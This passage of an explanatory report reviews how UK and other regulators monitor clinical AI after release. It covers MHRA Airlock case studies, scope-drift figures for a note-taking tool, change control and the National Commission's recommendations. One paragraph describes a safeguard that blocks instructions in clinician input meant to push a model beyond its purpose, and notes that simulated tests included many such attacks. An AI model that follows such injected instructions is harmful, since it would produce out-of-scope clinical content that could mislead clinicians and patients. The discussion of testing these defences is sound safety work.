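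| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Converse with and monitor people losing weight | Workshop only |
| Eye2Gene | Helps to detect genetic eye disease | Workshop only |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | Workshop only |

Experts therefore discussed four of the seven without any new testing. The companies also ran the tests and wrote the case studies themselves, with advice from the MHRA. The findings are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

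TORTUS supplied the clearest figures. The company processed real cases in the background in a *shadow run*, much like a silent trial, and compared the results with those from simulated data. It was looking for "scope drift", which is output beyond the product's intended purpose. For example, a tool that should only record a consultation might add a diagnosis the clinician never made. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives the results for a filter called the Shell, which removes invented content before the clinician sees the note.

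| | Simulated data | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of text with scope drift, without the filter | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Chunks of text with scope drift, with the filter | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Reduction | 86% | 55% |
| Precision score with the filter (1 is perfect) | 0.998 | 0.989 |

The Shell helped in both settings, but in practice it left more than four times as much drift as the simulation had suggested. The MHRA nonetheless describes it as consistently effective in both.

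Drift in a small percentage of chunks can also affect many notes. The MHRA reports possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without safeguards and 20% with them. These figures fit the percentages in the table if a note has about 17 chunks and drift in one chunk does not make it more likely in another. On the same assumptions, the simulated result with the filter on implies drift in only 5% of notes. A developer could quote 1.3% of chunks or 20% of notes for the same software, so the unit matters here as much as it did for Pieces.

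A second safeguard did well in the simulation but made no significant difference in practice. It screens any extra information clinicians type in and blocks instructions that would push the model beyond its purpose. The simulated tests contained many deliberate attacks of this kind, but real users rarely tried any. The safeguard may still be worth having against rare misuse. The MHRA's experts concluded more broadly that developers can prepare for attacks that seldom happen while missing the ordinary variety of clinical work.

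The shadow run measured drift rather than harm. TORTUS requires clinicians to review every note before it enters the record, and the figures do not show how much of the drift the clinicians' review would have caught.

A product can also move beyond its purpose through small additions. Numan's workshop considered a weight-loss assistant that remembered a user's history, used clinician-reviewed blood results, and tailored its advice to the user's condition. Each feature seemed fairly harmless alone, but together they made participants think of the product as a medical device. The MHRA therefore recommends that developers periodically review how features work together.

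### Falling scrutiny and meaningful thresholds

The Airlock's experts also expected users to check less carefully as they got used to a reliable product. With TORTUS's precision at 0.989, a clinician could read many correct notes between errors. The MHRA concludes that developers should not treat human oversight as a fixed control. It suggests that developers track how long clinicians spend on each note and how much they edit, since a fall in either could mean that clinicians are checking less carefully.

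This conclusion comes from workshop discussion, and the programme did not measure anyone's attention over time, but it agrees with the experiments on over-reliance described earlier. The proposed signals are also ambiguous. A clinician may spend less time on a note because she has become careless or because the notes have improved. A hospital could tell the two apart by checking a sample of signed notes for errors she should have caught.

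The Airlock's other general finding was that a statistically detectable change is not always clinically important. If reviewers checked 100,000 statements before an update and 100,000 after it, a fall in accuracy from 98.9% to 98.8% would be statistically significant. The hundred extra errors could be trivial, such as misspelt street names, or serious, such as missing allergies. With rare diseases, a clinically important change may not be statistically detectable. If Eye2Gene's accuracy fell from 18 patients in 20 to 15 in 20, the change could easily be due to chance, but three more patients would have the wrong result.

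Participants in DeepX's workshop discussed how a developer could detect poor performance on skin tones that are uncommon in British data, and how it could correct this without making results worse for others. The MHRA advises developers to justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds, and to monitor subgroups where the differences matter to patients.

### Revising the safety case

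Each stage produces evidence for or against particular claims in the safety case, so someone has to revise the safety case after each stage. Suppose a silent trial of the vancomycin software covers 1,000 dosing decisions, and in 60 of them the latest kidney result is more than 24 hours old. The software withholds its recommendation in 58 of those. In the other two, it makes a recommendation because the laboratory recorded the wrong time and the software treated an old result as new.

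This disproves the safety case's assumption that the laboratory records times correctly. The hospital would raise its estimate of the hazard's probability, ask the laboratory to fix the fault, and repeat the trial before showing any doses to physicians. It would also record the date, the software version and who accepted the remaining risk. If physicians later saw the recommendations, they would need to know that the software depends on the times the laboratory records.

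Evidence from use can also show that a control is weaker than it first appeared. Paige's safety case counts an extra stain as a control, but pathologists ordered it less often when they had the software. A revised case should give that control less weight or require the stain for certain biopsies.

A hospital that sets a limit of 1% for serious errors and then finds 2% may be tempted to make the safety case consistent again by raising the limit. There may be a good reason to do so, such as finding that physicians make the same errors in 4% of cases. The safety case should record both the original limit and the reason for changing it, and preferably someone outside the project should approve the change.

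### Authorising changes in advance

Evidence from use helps little if the developer cannot act on it. If every correction needed a new application, a known fault might stay in place for months. Predetermined change control plans, which US law already permits, can avoid this delay. A good plan lists the changes and their tests, sets the results required for each change to go ahead, and explains how to return to the old version.

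NHS England's plan for Safe Summarisation covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring. It uses the same measures for monitoring and updates, including the rate of invented content and the completeness of summaries. A proposed change is blocked if it fails any set threshold, and people must sign off any change that passes. The project found that automated scores could not replace clinicians' judgment, and that using one language model to grade another was not enough on its own.

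The hardest part of such a plan is deciding which changes to include. One change DeepX's workshop considered was removing the step in which a clinician confirms the AI's result. This might leave the model unchanged, but it removes a safeguard and could put the product in a higher risk class. Replacing the underlying language model could be a minor or major change, depending on how similar the two models are. The MHRA therefore recommends judging a change by its effect on the product's purpose, risk and users as well as by its technical type.

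Britain had no formal rules for these plans during the Airlock's second phase. Draft regulations published in 2026 would introduce such rules, but only for products already overseen by an approved body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The rules would not cover Class I products, which include TORTUS, or general diagnostic tests such as PANProfiler.

### The National Commission's recommendations

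The National Commission into the Regulation of AI, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The foreword to its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), argues that trust "cannot be assumed" and that any technology has to prove its worth. The commission's main conclusion is that regulation should match the level of risk, continue throughout a product's life and involve the whole health system.

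The independent commission's best-known proposal is *staged authorisation*, which would permit limited, supervised use at first and wider use only once there is evidence from practice. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to British learner drivers' L-plates. According to HTN, developers could begin with hospitals that have shown they are ready for AI, under extra controls, while they gather evidence for full authorisation. Much would depend on the evidence the MHRA required before lifting the restrictions.

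The commission also made recommendations about what should happen once a product is in use:

- **Monitoring.** Devices would be subject to continuous monitoring in practice, and developers would report on performance more regularly, including when it gets worse.
- **Public information.** Anyone could search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents.
- **Contracts.** Developers and health care providers would write into their contracts which risk controls each must carry out.
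- **Enforcement.** The MHRA would get stronger powers, including fines for developers that break the law.

Shared contracts would help close a gap that runs from developer to physician. If the safety case for the vancomycin software depends on weekend pharmacists, the contract could require the hospital to provide them and to tell the developer if it stops doing so. HTN quotes the commission's concern that front-line staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

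A public list of incidents would also give physicians information they now lack, but the counts could mislead. Twenty incidents in a million uses may be a better record than two in a thousand, and a hospital that looks hard for errors will report more of them than a hospital that doesn't. Readers would need to know how widely hospitals used each product and how they searched for problems.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, though this does not yet mean new rules. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The government has committed only to "exploring" staged authorisation.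 A third phase of the Airlock, now open to applicants, will focus on monitoring and safely managing products after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

### Monitoring duties in the United States and the European Union

US and EU law both require developers to watch for harm after release. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires more routine analysis, while the US rules for most AI devices rely more on complaints and reports of individual events.

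| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | No general requirement for cleared devices, though the FDA can order a study of some | Required for every device |
| Regular safety report | Not generally required for cleared devices | Every year for higher-risk classes, at least every two years for Class IIa |
| Developer's deadline for reporting serious harm | Usually 30 days | Usually 15 days, or 10 after a death |
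| Hospital's duty | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device | Depends mainly on national law |

The EU regulation also requires developers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could alter the balance of benefit and risk. Such a rise can reveal a gradual decline that no single report would show. The requirement works only if somebody records the incidents, and a physician who corrects a wrong dose may not think of it as an incident.

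Neither of these device laws requires hospitals to test a system's accuracy regularly on their own patients. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In Britain, rules made in 2024 strengthened developers' duties to monitor their devices, but the MHRA notes that the rules are still designed for problems that appear as distinct, detectable events, whereas an AI system's performance may drift slowly.

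### Objections to learning from use

Gathering evidence after release exposes some patients to risk so that later patients can be safer. Supporters of staged release can reply that these patients would face the same risk if the hospital introduced the system all at once, and so would many more. If a system seriously harms one patient in 200, supervised use with 400 patients would harm about two, and immediate release to 20,000 would harm about 100. Staged release compares less well with further testing before release, which would expose no patients. The lower total also does little for the two patients harmed, who may never have known that the system was on trial. The commission found that patients want to know when AI is used in their care, and the case for telling them is strongest in the early stages.

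Small hospitals may be unable to do the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems for it. A clinic that can check only 20 recommendations a month would need ten months to check the 200 in the earlier example. In the United States, the duty on health care facilities to report harm does not cover physicians' own offices.

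Ten clinics could pool their results and reach 200 in a month. A shared check would detect a fault in the software quickly but could miss a fault at one clinic, such as a laboratory that records the wrong times. The commission's answer includes tools to help providers judge whether they are ready, and a shared collection of good practice. Clear contracts would also help. The Health Innovation Network argued in *Aligning vision and reality* that the biggest risk is "poorly defined responsibility" rather than shared responsibility. But if staged authorisation begins only in well-prepared hospitals, the evidence will come from places unlike the small clinics that may use the product next.

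Harm may also go unreported. When a patient with sepsis dies after receiving too little fluid, the disease can appear to be the cause, and nobody may suspect the software that recommended the dose. The commission wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which the British public and health professionals report problems with medicines and devices, but better forms will not help much if people don't recognise the problem. In random checks, reviewers look at cases that nobody has complained about, although they can still miss an error when there is no agreed right answer. Comparing patients' outcomes on wards with and without the system is slower, but it does not depend on anyone spotting the mistake.

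Finally, delaying a useful system can lead to deaths. Suppose a system would prevent one death in every 1,000 patients and a hospital treats 400 suitable patients a month. A three-month silent trial would then mean about 1.2 more deaths than using the system immediately. If the system instead caused one extra death per 1,000, the same trial would prevent about 1.2 deaths, provided that it revealed the problem. Since a silent trial cannot detect harm from how physicians use the advice, a hospital with good evidence of benefit from similar patients may be right to keep the trial short and move on to supervised use. It could also train staff during the trial to shorten the overall delay. The commission presents staged authorisation partly as a way to give patients earlier access to new systems, but this depends on regulators and hospitals being as willing to lift restrictions after good results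 as to stop after bad ones.
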